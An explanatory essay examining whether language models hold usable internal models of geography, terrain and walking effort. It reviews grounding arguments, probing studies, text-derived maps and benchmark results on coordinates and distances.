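# Do language models have usable world models of terrain, distance and physical effort?

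## The claim and what a usable world model would be

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them how far it is to the next village, or whether someone with a bad knee could manage a path, as readily as they ask about history or code. A typical question is how long a hill walk will take, and how hard it will be, if the route climbs 900 m over 6 km and then descends 6 km back to the start.

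Many people think a language model cannot know the physical world. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, told an audience in April 2026 that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" in her essay *From Words to Worlds*. Both have founded companies that build a rival kind of system, so they have a commercial interest in this view, though that does not refute it. The French data protection authority CNIL, in *From language models to world models*, quotes a statement that such models "operate within symbols, not within space and time". A scholarly paper, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026),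 catalogues mistakes about the size and weight of objects, about what is above or inside what, and about gravity and force, and attributes them largely to the limits of text itself.

As an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. Language models learn from text.
2. Knowledge of terrain, distance and physical effort needs perception or a body.
3. So on these matters the models hold only associations between words.
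4. So nobody can rely on their answers.

Premises 3 and 4 are conclusions, since 3 follows from 1 and 2, and 4 follows from 3. Premise 2 belongs to an old philosophical dispute about grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. The "or" in it matters because the argument doesn't apply to a model trained on photographs and video if seeing is enough, but no amount of video will help if bodily experience is required. The step from 3 to 4 is also weaker than it looks, because people can plan journeys with a printed table of distances between towns even though the table has no understanding.

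### How a language model produces an answer

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's list and mixes in numbers from the tokens before it, so "bank" after "river" gets a different list from "bank" after "savings". The list a layer computes for a token is called an activation. In Meta's Llama-2 models, which Gurnee and Tegmark searched for geographic information in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), an activation holds between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model. The program uses the last activation to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

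A language model's computation depends on billions of numbers set during training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust those numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They don't give the model a map or ask it to keep one. But some web pages give the length and climb of a path, followed by "allow about" and a number of hours. Across thousands of such pages about different hills, a model will predict that number better if something inside it relates length and climb to time.

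Gurnee and Tegmark set out two rival hypotheses about what a language model learns. It may learn a huge collection of correlations, or, in compressing its training text, it may arrive at a compact model of whatever produced that text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) allows for the second, saying that a predictor may pick up the structure of an environment without being trained to. The usual example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves whose activations track the state of the board. The result shows that a predictor can do this, but an Othello board has only 64 squares and fixed rules, so it doesn't settle whether the same happens for terrain.

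Recent models can also write out their working before they answer. DeepSeek V4, for instance, has three settings, from a quick reply to extended reasoning. A model that divides 900 by 6,000 in writing can reach 15% without a stored sense of steepness. Two tests of the same model may therefore measure different things if only one allows written working.

### Which models learn only from text

Premise 1 was a fair description of the models that made the argument popular. Llama-2 learned from text alone. DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, still looks like a text model. Its model card lists text as the only modality, or medium the model handles, but does not break down the training data by medium (DeepSeek, 2026).

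For many leading systems the premise is now false. They are multimodal, meaning they handle images, sound or video as well as text, and their developers train them on such data. OpenAI's summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra under the EU's AI Act lists text, image, video and audio as the contents of the public datasets it used. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the pre-training data of the Gemini 3 Pro family as web documents, code, images, audio and video. DeepSeek also released a multimodal model built on the smaller V4 in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026).

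A defender of the claim could make the weaker claim that models get very little from images. Fei-Fei Li argued this in 2025, writing that the best multimodal models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. Rao's *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% in October 2026 on ERQA, a benchmark of physical and spatial problems in three-dimensional settings. ERQA may not contain the tasks Li had in mind, and a robotics benchmark is weak evidence about how models judge hillsides. Still, the unqualified statement that image-trained models only guess at spatial questions is out of date.

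Another reason to study text-only models is that they are the cleanest test of premise 2. Good walking times from a text-only model would be evidence against the premise, whereas a multimodal model might have learned to give them from images. A text-only model's failure would not confirm the premise, because the model may be too small or trained on too little text about hills. Some older experiments therefore bear on the argument more directly than tests of the newest systems do.

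### What counts as a world model

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) starts by acknowledging that "world model" has no precise definition. In practice the term has at least two meanings, and people who use different ones can misunderstand each other for a long time.

In one tradition, a world model is a simulator. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a large network to learn a compressed representation of a simulated environment, then trained a small controller to act using that representation. LeCun similarly defines a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A 2026 survey, also titled *World Models*, gives a similar definition and adds that the model need only represent the aspects of the world that suffice for useful prediction and control.

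Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), ask for less. For them it is enough that a network represents the current state of the world. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera sees a living room and whose network reduces the scene to the robot's place on a floor plan, which is all it needs to decide where to drive. Applied to a language model, the definition has four parts. Let α be the process by which people write about the world, f the computation that leads from their text to the model's activations, and g a simple way of reading those activations, such as a linear formula. Let φ be a simple measurement of the world itself, say the latitude of a town. The activations contain a world model if

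φ = g ∘ f ∘ α

Reading the activations gives, to a good approximation, the same result as measuring the world. It is important that g be simple, because a complicated enough g could compute the result by itself, and the match would then not show that the network models the world.

Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. The network has not learned the structure if the same simple reading works on the raw input, and finding the structure inside the network is unsurprising if the task requires it as output. They also expect general-purpose systems to have at most local world models, which work for some subjects and are absent for others. A model could, for example, have a decent map of cities but nothing comparable for the slope of the terrain.

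For questions about hills and distances, the less demanding notion of a world model is the better one, with the added condition that the system uses the model. A world model is then an internal structure that mirrors relations in the world and that a system uses to answer questions about it. A list of memorised facts doesn't qualify. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and say it would be unhelpful to call the table a model of the game. The definition doesn't require a simulator, since a static map is enough. Gurnee and Tegmark grant that the maps they looked for are not a dynamic model of causes. LeCun could therefore be right that language models do not simulate the results of actions, and a language model could still hold a good map. For the hill walk, a map would not be quite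 enough, because a walking time is a prediction about an action, so the model would also need some way to get from distance and climb to hours.

### Five questions in place of one

A world model is usable if it is accurate enough, and if the system actually draws on it, when the system answers a new question or recommends an action. That bundles together five things that researchers have to test separately:

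1. Does the model answer correctly?
2. Can an observer read the information from its activations?
3. Does the model use that information when it answers?
4. Does it generalise to places it has not read about?
5. Does the knowledge govern its decisions?

For the second question, researchers use a probe, a simple predictor trained to read a quantity such as latitude from activations. For the third, they use an intervention, which means changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Li and colleagues describe earlier work on a network that had learned to continue Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single neuron in it that tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

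A simple example shows that the questions can have different answers. Four villages, A, B, C and D, lie along a straight road at 0, 4, 9 and 15 km. There are six distances between pairs of villages.

The first program stores the six distances in a table. It answers every question correctly, but nothing in it corresponds to a village's position on the road. An observer could work out the positions from the table, but the program does not.

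The second program stores the four positions next to the table and takes its answers from the table. The positions can be read from the program, but changing B's position from 4 to 6 changes none of the answers, so the program does not use them. Li and colleagues describe the same situation in a network where one part of the activations contains a world model and the output depends entirely on another part.

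The third program finds distances by subtracting one position from another. If B's position changes to 6, its distances from A, C and D all change together, to 6, 3 and 9 km, and remain consistent. But the program can handle only the four villages it started with. Given a village E that lies 3 km beyond D, it cannot calculate that E is 18 km from A.

The fourth program can. Suppose somebody in A asks it whether to walk to D for lunch, leaving at noon and getting home by three. The program recommends the walk, because its advice comes from a separate set of phrases that pair lunch in a village with a pleasant stroll. Asked for the distance, it gives 15 km. Covering the 30 km round trip in three hours would mean running at 10 km/h without stopping to eat. The program's knowledge of the distance is correct, readable, in use and general, but it has no influence on the advice.

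The toy case also gives a reason to expect a real network to store positions. A thousand villages on one road have 499,500 distances between them but only 1,000 positions, so a network with limited capacity saves a lot of space by storing positions. However, the answer to one of the five questions does not settle the others. A model can store a readable position and still give a wrong answer, and a probe may find nothing only because it tests for the information in the wrong form.

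### What the hill walk requires

A person or a model needs several pieces of information to estimate how long the walk of 6 km up and 6 km back will take and how hard it will be.

- The route distance, which is the distance along the path, here 12 km in all. The straight-line distance from the start to the summit may be much shorter if the path zigzags.
- The climb, and what the 900 m refers to. It could be the difference in elevation (height above sea level) between the bottom and the top, or the sum of every ascent on the way up. On a path that dips and rises again the second figure is larger, and the way down then includes some climbing.
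- How the climb is spread out. Slope is change in height divided by horizontal distance, so the way up averages about 15%. Four level kilometres followed by two at 45% would have the same totals and make a very different day.
- The ground and the conditions: a gravel track or loose rock, dry or under snow.
- The walker's weight, load and fitness, and how often the walker stops.
- Some rule that turns all this into physical effort, which is the bodily cost of the journey. Strictly that means energy spent, and more loosely it means time. The rule has to cover the descent as well as the ascent.

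How much of this the model must supply depends on how the user asks. If the question states the distance and the climb, the model needs a rule and some arithmetic, and it could do well without information about any real hill. If the user names only the hill and the car park, the model must also supply the distance and the climb, from memory if the hill is famous and by inference if it isn't. If the user asks at two o'clock on a November afternoon whether to set off, the model must also compare its time estimate with the remaining daylight and base its recommendation on the result.

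## Whether text can carry physical knowledge

Premise 2 of the argument is that knowledge of terrain, distance and physical effort needs perception or a body. Its best-known defences are thought experiments about whether a learner who has only words could find out what they mean. Even if it couldn't, such a learner might still give a hill walker correct answers, as a printed table of distances does.

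### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read its output. He argued against the theory that thinking is manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. He began with John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. The man's replies could satisfy a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of them.

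Harnad gives the example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more characters. A good code-breaker learning Chinese as a second language might still succeed, because they already have a language and know what the world contains. But Harnad argues that someone learning it as a first language would only ever get from one symbol to another.

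Harnad's solution starts with the senses. A system first forms a copy of what reaches its sensors, which lets it tell one horse from another. Then it learns which features separate horses from everything else and attaches a name to that category. Once it has several such names, it can combine them into descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Somebody who has seen loose stones and walked up a slope can learn the word "scree" from one sentence. So Harnad accepts that words can carry physical knowledge, but not to a learner who starts with only words.

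Harnad's argument still has force against language models, although he was attacking rule-following symbol systems and classed neural networks as non-symbolic, even proposing them for the job of learning sensory features. A network trained on text receives only tokens, which are as arbitrary as Chinese characters are to Searle's man. A better objection to his argument is that language models learn from far more text than a dictionary contains, including timetables, route descriptions, coordinates and complaints about sore knees. In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad still holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, meaning a link to the world through sensing and acting, but he suggests that constraints in human language at very large scale may explain some of their coherence.

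Whether text can carry physical knowledge depends a lot on whether people need their senses to understand language. According to one theory, a person who reads about kicking a ball partly simulates the kick. Trott says in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that if such simulation is a necessary part of comprehension, it seems fair to rule out in advance that text-only models understand language. But Pavlick (2023) points out in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that informed people disagree about how far human meanings depend on grounding, so a lack of grounding doesn't automatically disqualify a language model as a model of the mind. Researchers should therefore look for measurable differences between grounded and ungrounded systems.

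In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding means getting from e to i. A language model, in their sense, is trained only on expressions, and they conclude that it cannot learn which intents go with them.

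Bender and Koller support this with a well-known thought experiment. A and B, two English speakers on separate desert islands, talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only needs to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A reads meaning into it. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

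The bear attack is the weakest part of Bender and Koller's octopus story, because the octopus had only overheard two people chatting, and they had never discussed bears. A modern training corpus contains survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller can answer that manuals are still only form, and that their argument holds for any amount of form. But then the octopus's failure to help A is no evidence for the argument, because an octopus that had read such manuals could have sent A sensible advice.

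Their conclusion also does not establish premise 2, because their argument concerns what a speaker intends, which they warn against confusing with the truth about the world. Suppose A and B had telegraphed each other after every walk, giving its length, its climb and the hours it took. The octopus could work out how the hours depend on the other two figures, and then predict the time for a walk that neither of them had done. It still could not pick out a hill from a row of objects, but A would get a usable estimate, provided that she and B had reported their walks accurately and had not left out something important, such as the loose rock that slowed them down.

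### Correspondence and use

A further question is whether anything inside such an octopus, or a language model, would represent hills. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines one theory that would allow this, on which one structure can represent another if the relations among its parts mirror those among the other's parts. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain where certain cells fire when the animal is in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so the pattern of links between cells mirrors the layout of the ground, even though the links are not themselves distances.

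Such matches are cheap, however. With enough freedom in pairing things up, anybody can find a match between almost any two structures. Theorists therefore add conditions, and Williams quotes a summary of them by Lee and Calder:

1. The system undertakes some task, such as getting to a place.
2. The outcome depends on a component whose structure resembles the things the task concerns.
3. Success depends on how close the resemblance is.

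Williams derives two tests from this. The first, causal sensitivity, requires the system's processing to respond to the internal relations. The program that stored the villages' positions but took its answers from a table would fail it. The second, success relevance, requires the match between those relations and the things they represent to help explain the system's success. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids. Even if the brain used the distances between its patterns, their match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

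Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as evidence of causal sensitivity. They found that a language model gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to the activation for Poland. When they added the same list to the activation for China, the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is only part of the mechanism, but the result suggests that models compute with relations between activations.

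Success relevance is harder to show for a system that deals only in text, because one has to decide what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody notices. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland, but ordinary next-token training would reward the answer because it matches what people write. Similarly, if a landslide lengthened a 6 km path to 8 km and guidebooks kept printing 6, training would reward a model for predicting "6". Many chatbots are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Williams thinks this is an additional reason for a model to develop structures that track the world, since raters can prefer an answer because it is true. This applies only as far as the raters know the facts, and few are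 likely to have walked the path.

Another possible explanation is that a model's internal map matches the world only because it matches the statistics of words, which also match the world. To test this, Williams proposes changing a model's activations to fit either the structure of the world or the statistics of words more closely, and seeing which change improves its answers more. The test needs cases where the two differ, as they may for Australia, which people probably mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Researchers have started to intervene on geographic activations, but the experiment Williams discusses did not include this comparison. Williams concludes that training on text alone does not in principle prevent a model from representing the world, and that only experiments can show whether a given model does.

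A language model could still be useful for planning a walk under the rival explanation, which assumes that word statistics mirror the world. If they mirror it closely enough, a model that follows them will usually be right.

### Maps from word counts

Newspapers tend to mention neighbouring towns together, since neighbours share roads, storms, football leagues and court cases. Counts of these joint mentions can be enough on their own to draw a map. Consider again the four villages A, B, C and D, at 0, 4, 9 and 15 km along a straight road, and suppose that the number of articles mentioning any two of them is inversely proportional to the distance between them. The local paper might then have 495 articles mentioning A and B, 396 for B and C, 330 for C and D, 220 for A and C, 180 for B and D, and 132 for A and D.

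A person who could not read the paper could still take the reciprocal of each count. The reciprocals 1/495, 1/220 and 1/132 are in the ratio 4 to 9 to 15, the same as the distances from A to B, C and D. Only one arrangement of points on a line fits all six counts, apart from its mirror image. To work out how long a kilometre is or which end of the road lies to the west, the person would also need outside facts, such as one known distance and one known direction.

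Real counts are noisy and real towns don't lie in a row, so researchers use a method called multidimensional scaling. It takes a dissimilarity δᵢⱼ for every pair of places and looks for points xᵢ in the plane whose distances fit those values as well as possible, for example by making this sum small:

Σ (δᵢⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)²

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used latent semantic analysis to measure how similarly newspaper text uses the names of the 50 largest cities in the United States. This technique counts how often each word occurs in each passage and compresses the resulting table, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists of numbers even if they never occur together. The researchers then scaled the similarities into positions, which correlated with the cities' actual longitude and latitude. They found the same with a simpler method that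 counts how often the names occur together. Avery, Goldstone and Jones, in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, mention that models of this family have also rebuilt maps from novels.

The evidence is strong that text alone can convey the rough layout of cities. Neither method involves a camera or a body, and both are far cruder than a language model, which can also learn from a phrase like "thirty miles north of". But individual cities can still be far out of place even when the overall layout correlates with longitude and latitude. Distance is also just one reason for mentioning two cities together. New York and Los Angeles, for example, appear together in many articles although they are far apart. *Extracting and analyzing semantic relatedness between cities using news articles* (Hu, Ye and Shaw, 2017) found that the connection between cities weakened with distance to varying degrees. Large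 cities are also the easy case, because reporters write about them every day. Few people write about the path up a minor hill, and a map made from longitude and latitude doesn't show height.

### Hills in the names of villages

Some evidence on height comes from Wales, where many settlement names describe the ground. In *Terrain signatures in Welsh settlement names*, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026) tested whether the names still fit. They selected 101 settlements whose names contain *bryn* (hill) or *mynydd* (mountain), and 139 whose names contain *cwm* (valley) or *pant* (hollow), from a set of 3,757. They compared each settlement's elevation with that of the terrain within 2 km, so that a village on a knoll in low country would count as high.

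After adjustment for location and settlement type, places with hill names were on average 24.4 m higher relative to their surroundings than places with valley names (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 38.1 m). The difference was 19.2 m with a 1 km radius and 25.9 m with a 5 km radius. A second source of elevation data gave 24.1 m. Places named with a word for river or stream were also closer to rivers. A similar test for woodland names failed because the statistical model did not converge.

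They then tested whether a place's name helps to predict its height in a part of Wales left out of the prediction model's training data. Knowing whether the name was a hill name or a valley name helped a little, cutting the mean squared error by 4.6% to 7.3%, depending on the size of the areas left out. The typical error fell from about 39 to 38 metres at the low end of that range and from about 42 to 41 metres at the high end. In some areas the predictions got worse.

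This study did not involve a language model, and a place name alone is not enough to plan a walk. The result is interesting because a name is about the smallest piece of text there is. A model that has never read a description of a village can still get a slight hint about its position from the letters *bryn* in its name, and a full description will contain many more such hints.

If premise 2 means that text contains no information about distance and terrain, it is false. A defender can still appeal to the other half of the premise, which concerns the body, and argue that text may record where a hill is and how high it is, but not how much effort it takes to climb.

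### Ratings of the senses and the body

The most direct evidence for that position comes from Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used two large collections of people's ratings of English words. Some scales have no direct connection with the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others measure how far people experience the thing through senses such as sight, touch and smell, or through actions of the foot and leg, the hand and arm, the torso, the mouth or the rest of the head. The researchers had four models rate about 4,400 words on the same scales. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were trained on text only, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also trained on images. The first prompts produced replies that the models had no body, so the researchers asked instead how far *human beings*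 experience each thing.

One test is whether a model agrees with an individual person as well as another person would. There was no sign that the model agreed less in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales unrelated to the senses, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on bodily action. All six of the comparisons in the last two groups came from GPT-4. When the researchers compared how the scales jointly arrange the words, agreement was again weakest for bodily action in the two OpenAI models, but the Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on action.

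The foot and leg scale is the closest to hill walking. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives the correlation between model and human ratings on that scale. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank the words in the same order, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4, compared with about 0.9 for both models on pleasantness.

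Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on action. People may seldom write about which muscles they use, leaving little text for models to learn from, or knowledge of action may depend on having a body. Only the second explanation supports premise 2, and the ratings don't show which is right. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes a study in which Wu and colleagues trained models further on some of the human ratings, and the models' own ratings improved substantially. This fits the first explanation better, since the models improved without a body, although the training may partly have taught them how people use the scale.

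Learning from images seems to help. On the scale for sight, the correlation rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also tended to gain more over GPT-3.5 on scales more closely related to sight. This relation accounted for 70% of the variation in the gains, compared with 26% for Gemini over PaLM. But the models in each pair differ in much more than whether they learned from images. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a text model, and it performed about as well as GPT-4, so images are probably not the only way to close the gap.

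The models in the main study are now old, and newer ones do better when asked directly. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, self-motion and space. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76 on average, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87, and larger models tended to match people's ratings more closely.

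The result was very different on a freer task, in which the researchers named an abstract concept, such as justice, and asked for four things that came to mind. They sorted the answers into types, including bodily or sensory experience, emotion and word association, and compared the mix for each concept with people's. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and training on images did not close the gap. The models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people do.

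An unusual association is not an error, and a result about "justice" may not apply to terrain. The contrast still matters for whether knowledge is usable, because a model may rate the bodily side of a word quite well when asked and yet not mention it otherwise. A walker who asks only for "a nice route to the lake" has not asked about the bodily side. Some evidence also suggests that models hold more knowledge than their answers show. In two small Gemma 3 models that gave poor ratings on the sensory scales, Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features that tracked the human ratings on those scales. The features for space, quantity and time matched human ratings less closely.

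### "This" and "that"

Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, tested the use of "this" and "that", which is more closely related to distance. Children learn between the ages of two and three to say "this" for things within easy reach and "that" for things further away. Writers rarely say how far away the things are, so a learner that has only text has little evidence of the distinction.

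In one scene, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit. You are Ava, and you say, "Eat that plate of fruit," and somebody does. Which fruit is left: the one near Ava, the one near Irie, the one in the middle, or all of the above? If "that" excludes the plate in front of the speaker, the fruit near Ava must still be there. If you had said "this" instead, the fruit near Irie would have to be left. "All of the above" cannot be right because one plate is now empty.

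The researchers put such questions to 320 people, half of them English speakers and half Chinese, and to five models. The table gives the English results for scenes where "you" are the speaker. An answer fits the word if it names the plate that must be left, with or without the one in the middle.

| | "This": answer fits | "This": all of the above | "That": answer fits | "That": all of the above |
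|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.5% | 1% | 81.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 20% | 54% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 36% | 58% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 48% | 38% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 44% | 0% | 56% |

The fifth model, Qwen3 Max, usually chose "all of the above", but its published percentages add up to more than 100. The models also did not reproduce a difference between the two languages. English speakers were less consistent when the other person was speaking, and Chinese speakers split almost evenly over what "that" referred to.

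Wang and colleagues conclude that the models do not genuinely understand the contrast between near and far, but their results support a narrower claim. Each percentage for a model rests on five scenes with ten runs each, and GPT-5.1 did as well as people with "this". When the researchers changed the wording to "that plate of yours", Claude's share of fitting answers rose from 38% to 94%, compared with 89.5% for people. Claude could evidently keep track of where each plate was, but it had trouble using "that" alone to infer how far a plate was from the speaker. People asking about a walk often use such words ("is that ridge too far from here?") and expect the listener to know where they are standing.

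## What models answer about distance and direction

Someone who asks how far away a lake is, and which way to go, may want any of several quantities, and a model can get one right and another wrong. The most basic is location, usually given as latitude (the angle north or south of the equator) and longitude (the angle east or west of Greenwich). Two locations determine the straight-line distance d between them:

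d = 2R · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. These coordinates also determine the direction from one place to the other.

A model that has the coordinates still has to do this calculation or something equivalent. Location errors also matter far more over short distances. Suppose two villages lie 1 km apart, one due east of the other, and a model places each 300 m from its true position. If both errors point north, the calculated distance and direction are still correct. If one points north and the other south, the direction is 31° off, and if they point towards each other, the distance shrinks to 400 m. The same errors hardly matter for two cities 500 km apart.

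Route distance depends on where the paths and bridges are, and travel time also depends on speed, so neither can be worked out from coordinates alone. A person can also know the travel time between two cities without knowing where they are, for example by reading in a timetable that the train from Brussels to London takes about two hours.

Models can recognise a place and still get its location or distance wrong. *KilometerVision* (2026), a test of models that take video as input, includes a question about a restaurant in York. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the restaurant at the right moment in the video but gave the wrong address and coordinates. Claude also recognised it but incorrectly gave the distance as 140 m.

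### Land or water

In August 2025, an informal experiment posted online made world maps from the answers of language models from about ten families. The experimenter laid a grid over the globe and asked each model whether each point was over land or water. The points were usually two degrees apart, or about 220 km in latitude, which gives 16,200 points for a full grid. Each question started a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

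The shade of each point on the map shows a probability:

P(land) = p("Land") / (p("Land") + p("Water"))

If a model gives "Land" a probability of 60% and "Water" 20%, with the rest spread over other words, the point is scored as 75% land. These probabilities aren't available for Claude models and most Gemini models, so the experimenter usually asked them four times per point and counted the "Land" answers. Those maps are coarser because four answers allow only five shades.

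The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with 500 million parameters (the numbers set during training), answered "land" everywhere. The next size up put more land in the north-east than in the south-west. The 7-billion-parameter model separated the Americas and Oceania from Eurasia, and larger versions drew a recognisable Africa and South America. GPT-4.1 and the text-only Llama 3.1 405B drew some of the sharpest coastlines, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano did badly. Size was not the only factor. Llama 4 Scout did worse than the smaller and older Llama 3.1 70B, and a Qwen 2.5 model trained further for programming did worse than its general-purpose counterpart.

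Commenters on the experiment disagreed about what the maps show. A sceptical reader pointed out that training data probably includes public tables of coordinates and plenty of text about land and sea, so the maps may just show which geographic patterns survived training. Others suspected Wikipedia was the source, since many of its articles about places give coordinates. The experimenter replied that the exact question is unlikely to appear in the training data, and that the errors are informative. A small model that had only memorised places should show specks of land around well-known cities, but the small models drew large, smooth blobs where the continents are.

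The smoothness is good evidence against pure recall, but a model can produce it without much of an internal map. If 15° N, 12° E is land and 15° N, 14° E is land, then 15° N, 13° E probably is too, and a model can make that guess from the numbers alone. The format of a location evidently matters a great deal. One reader tried an addressing system that names each small square of the Earth with three unrelated words, so that the names of neighbouring squares have nothing in common. GPT-5 answered that an address in Westminster was probably at sea, even with web search.

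The test may also understate what models know. Many people can sketch Australia but would struggle to say what lies at 25° S, 130° E. A reader who asked GPT-4 to draw countries using code found that it placed some features better than the coordinate test would suggest. Researchers could learn more by asking a model for the same coastline in several ways and checking whether the mistakes match. If the model made Australia too large in its coordinate answers, its drawings and its stated distances, the three errors would be more likely to share a source.

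### Coordinates

*GPT4GEO* (Roberts, Das and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first broad tests of a language model's geography. The researchers gave GPT-4 the names of 160 settlements and asked for their coordinates. The errors grew as the settlements got smaller, and the largest was about 4,000 km. When the researchers gave coordinates and asked for the names, most of the answers were wrong. This is partly because the second task is harder, since coordinates 5 km from the centre of a town are still roughly right, while the name of a village 5 km away is wrong.

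Models are more accurate when asked for the broad region a point lies in than for a more specific place. Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025), in *The World As Large Language Models See It*, asked two models which of Austria's nine states contained each of 840 points, spaced 10 km apart. GPT-4o was right for 81% and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 86%. GPT-4o did much worse in the state of Salzburg, where it correctly identified the state for fewer than half of the points.

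The same researchers tested fine detail by asking each model 100 times for the coordinates of St Anne's Column, a monument in the centre of Innsbruck, to six decimal places (about 10 cm on the ground). The typical error (root mean square) was 268 m for GPT-4o and 317 m for Gemini. GPT-4o's answers were scattered and averaged 214 m too far north. Gemini's were close together but averaged 316 m too far north, so asking it repeatedly and checking whether the answers agreed would have given false confidence.

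Abbasi and colleagues suggest that better-known landmarks to the north, such as the Golden Roof, pulled the estimates towards them. This is plausible, but they based it on a map of one monument's surroundings. Gemini's average longitude was right to within about 3 m, so another possibility is that it combined a correct longitude with the latitude of something else. An error of 300 m is small enough for finding the right part of Innsbruck but too large for finding the start of a path.

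In newer results, larger models are much better at giving coordinates. *GeoBenchLLM* (Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues, 2026) includes 87 questions that ask for coordinates and counts an answer as correct if it falls within a fixed radius of the true point. The paper does not state the radius, so the scores are only useful for comparing models. Qwen3 models scored 1% with 0.6 billion parameters and 39% with 8 billion. OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B scored 48% and 72%.

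Letting the 8-billion-parameter model reason in writing before answering raised its coordinate score only from 39% to 43%. On a task where the question describes a grid with obstacles and asks for the shortest path between two squares, it raised the score from 53% to 92%. Written reasoning helps a model work with facts it has, but it can't supply a town's coordinates if the model never learned them.

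### Distances

Roberts and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for straight-line distances, using 40 pairs of cities for each continent and population group. In North America the average error was 51% for places with fewer than 20,000 people and 12.6% for cities with more than 500,000. In Europe the figures were 17.2% and 14.2%. The error also depended heavily on which cities were chosen, and another European sample gave 22.8%. For comparison, randomly shuffling the true distances among the pairs in that sample gave an error of 152%. GPT-4's answers were much better than guesses but too rough for most practical purposes.

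Percentages like these don't apply to a walk. *GPSBench* (2026), another test of coordinate skills, points out that a 5% error is 5 km over 100 km and 500 km over 10,000 km, and that the two matter in different ways. It notes that the GeoNames database, which Roberts and colleagues also used, represents each city by a single point and covers urban areas better than rural ones. The choice of point makes little difference to the distance between Paris and Moscow but can greatly change the distance between neighbouring towns.

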